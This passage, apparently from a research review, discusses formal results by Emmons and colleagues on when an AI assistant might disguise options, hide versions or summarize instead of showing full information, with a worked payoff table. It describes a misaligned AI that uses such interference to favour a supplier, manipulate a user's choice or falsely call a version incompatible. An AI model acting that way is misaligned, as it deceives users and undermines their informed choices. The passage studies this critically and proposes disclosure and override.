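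They could also earn 10.5 without a disguise if she used a code, choosing the first computer to mean "GPU" and the second to mean "CPU". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because people normally choose the option they like. If she can tell the AI which type she prefers, the pair earns 1 + 10 = 11, so disguising a computer is better than asking only if a question takes time or effort worth more than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues have in mind an AI that makes many decisions for someone who would find repeated questions tiresome, but one general question could cover many of those decisions.

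*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasizes that what a robot should infer from a human's action depends on her whole rule for choosing actions, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. For example, the researcher's choice would tell the AI about the type if she used the code, and about the brand if she didn't. In the oversight game from an earlier section, Tong assumes that the AI must ask to see whether the human wants to intervene, so an AI that acts without asking also loses a chance to learn her preferences.

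A robot can get people to reveal their goals without giving them false information, by changing the situation they respond to. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) tests this in a game of hide-and-seek, where a robot must work out which of several known strategies the hider is following. One of the researchers controlled the hider in the real-world trials, so those trials are weak evidence of how ordinary users would react.

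### Interfering to prevent mistakes

Even when neither member has private information, the AI may have a reason to interfere if the human makes mistakes. Suppose she must run a command with one of two options. The wrong option earns 0, and the right one earns 1 or 7 with equal probability. The AI can show her the full manual, which gives the exact payoffs, or a summary that shows only which option is better.

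Emmons and colleagues assume that the probability of her choosing an option with expected payoff u is proportional to e^(βu), so she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. β measures how reliable she is. The results below use β = 1.

| What she reads | Payoffs she compares | Chance of choosing correctly | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, when much is at stake | 7 and 0 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
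| Manual, when little is at stake | 1 and 0 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, overall | | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 and 0 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The summary works slightly better because she doesn't know when carelessness would do little harm. This doesn't mean an AI should hide more from people who make more mistakes. With β = 0.1, she earns 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary, because the manual makes her more careful when a mistake would matter most. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any set of payoffs, a sufficiently unreliable person does at least as well with the extra information.

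This reason for interference depends heavily on the model of human error. Emmons and colleagues give a more intuitive reason to prefer the summary, which is that people are more likely to misread a long manual. But their formula doesn't include the length of the text, and they didn't test any of this with people.

### Telling interference apart from deception

An AI with its own goals might also remove versions of a program to favour a supplier, disguise a computer to manipulate the user's choice, or leave an inconvenient fact out of a summary. The user would see the same result whether or not the AI shared their goal. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that AIs may interfere for a mixture of good and bad reasons.

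The paper avoids the word "deception" because a human who knows the AI's rule can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. That distinction holds in the paper's formal model, but it offers little protection to someone using a language model, because she doesn't know the rule the AI follows. The researcher who takes a disguised computer at face value believes something false, whatever the AI's motive.

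Communication removes some of the reasons for interfering. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the AI can tell the human everything it knows, some optimal pair of rules involves no interference, and she can take what she sees at face value. If she can also tell the AI everything she knows, it no longer needs to disguise her options to learn what she wants. These results don't cover human error. In the example with the manual, neither member has anything to tell the other, so communication doesn't remove the AI's reason to prefer the summary.

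Open channels would also make interference more suspicious. Suppose 5% of AIs have other goals and hide something in half of all cases. If well-meaning AIs hide something just as often, because they have no other way to communicate, then an AI that hides something still has a 5% chance of having other goals. If an open channel reduces the well-meaning AIs' rate to 5%, that chance rises to 34%. An AI that wanted to avoid suspicion would have to hide less, which would also help the user.

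But a channel doesn't make an AI honest or easy to understand. A misaligned AI could remove a good version from the list and say it was incompatible. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even when an AI can send text messages, because real communication takes time and people and AIs sometimes misunderstand each other. Their theorems also show only that *some* optimal pair avoids interference, so developers would still have to train the AI to follow such a rule.

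They suggest that an AI could disclose its interference and let the user override it. In the CUDA example, the AI could show every version and mark the incompatible ones. The programmer would do as well as with the edited list, and she could check the AI's claim by trying a marked version. In the example with two computers, asking is better than a disguise unless the question is too much trouble. In the example with the manual, always providing the full text loses only 0.07. If these examples are typical, developers would lose little by forbidding hidden interference, provided the AI can communicate in other ways.

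A ban on leaving anything out would be impractical, however. Emmons and colleagues mention assistants that search the web and return only summaries, and few people would want to read every page the assistant found. A more realistic rule would let the AI summarize but require it to keep the sources available and say what kind of material it left out.

Designers can also make AIs choose actions that are easy to interpret. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) presents a planning method for an agent whose observer sees only part of what happens. The agent can aim for *legibility*, making its goal easy to infer, or *predictability*, making its behavior easy to foresee. The method can handle a goal that changes while the agent is working. It has so far been tried on benchmark problems, which can't show whether a doctor would interpret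 an AI's actions as its designers intended.
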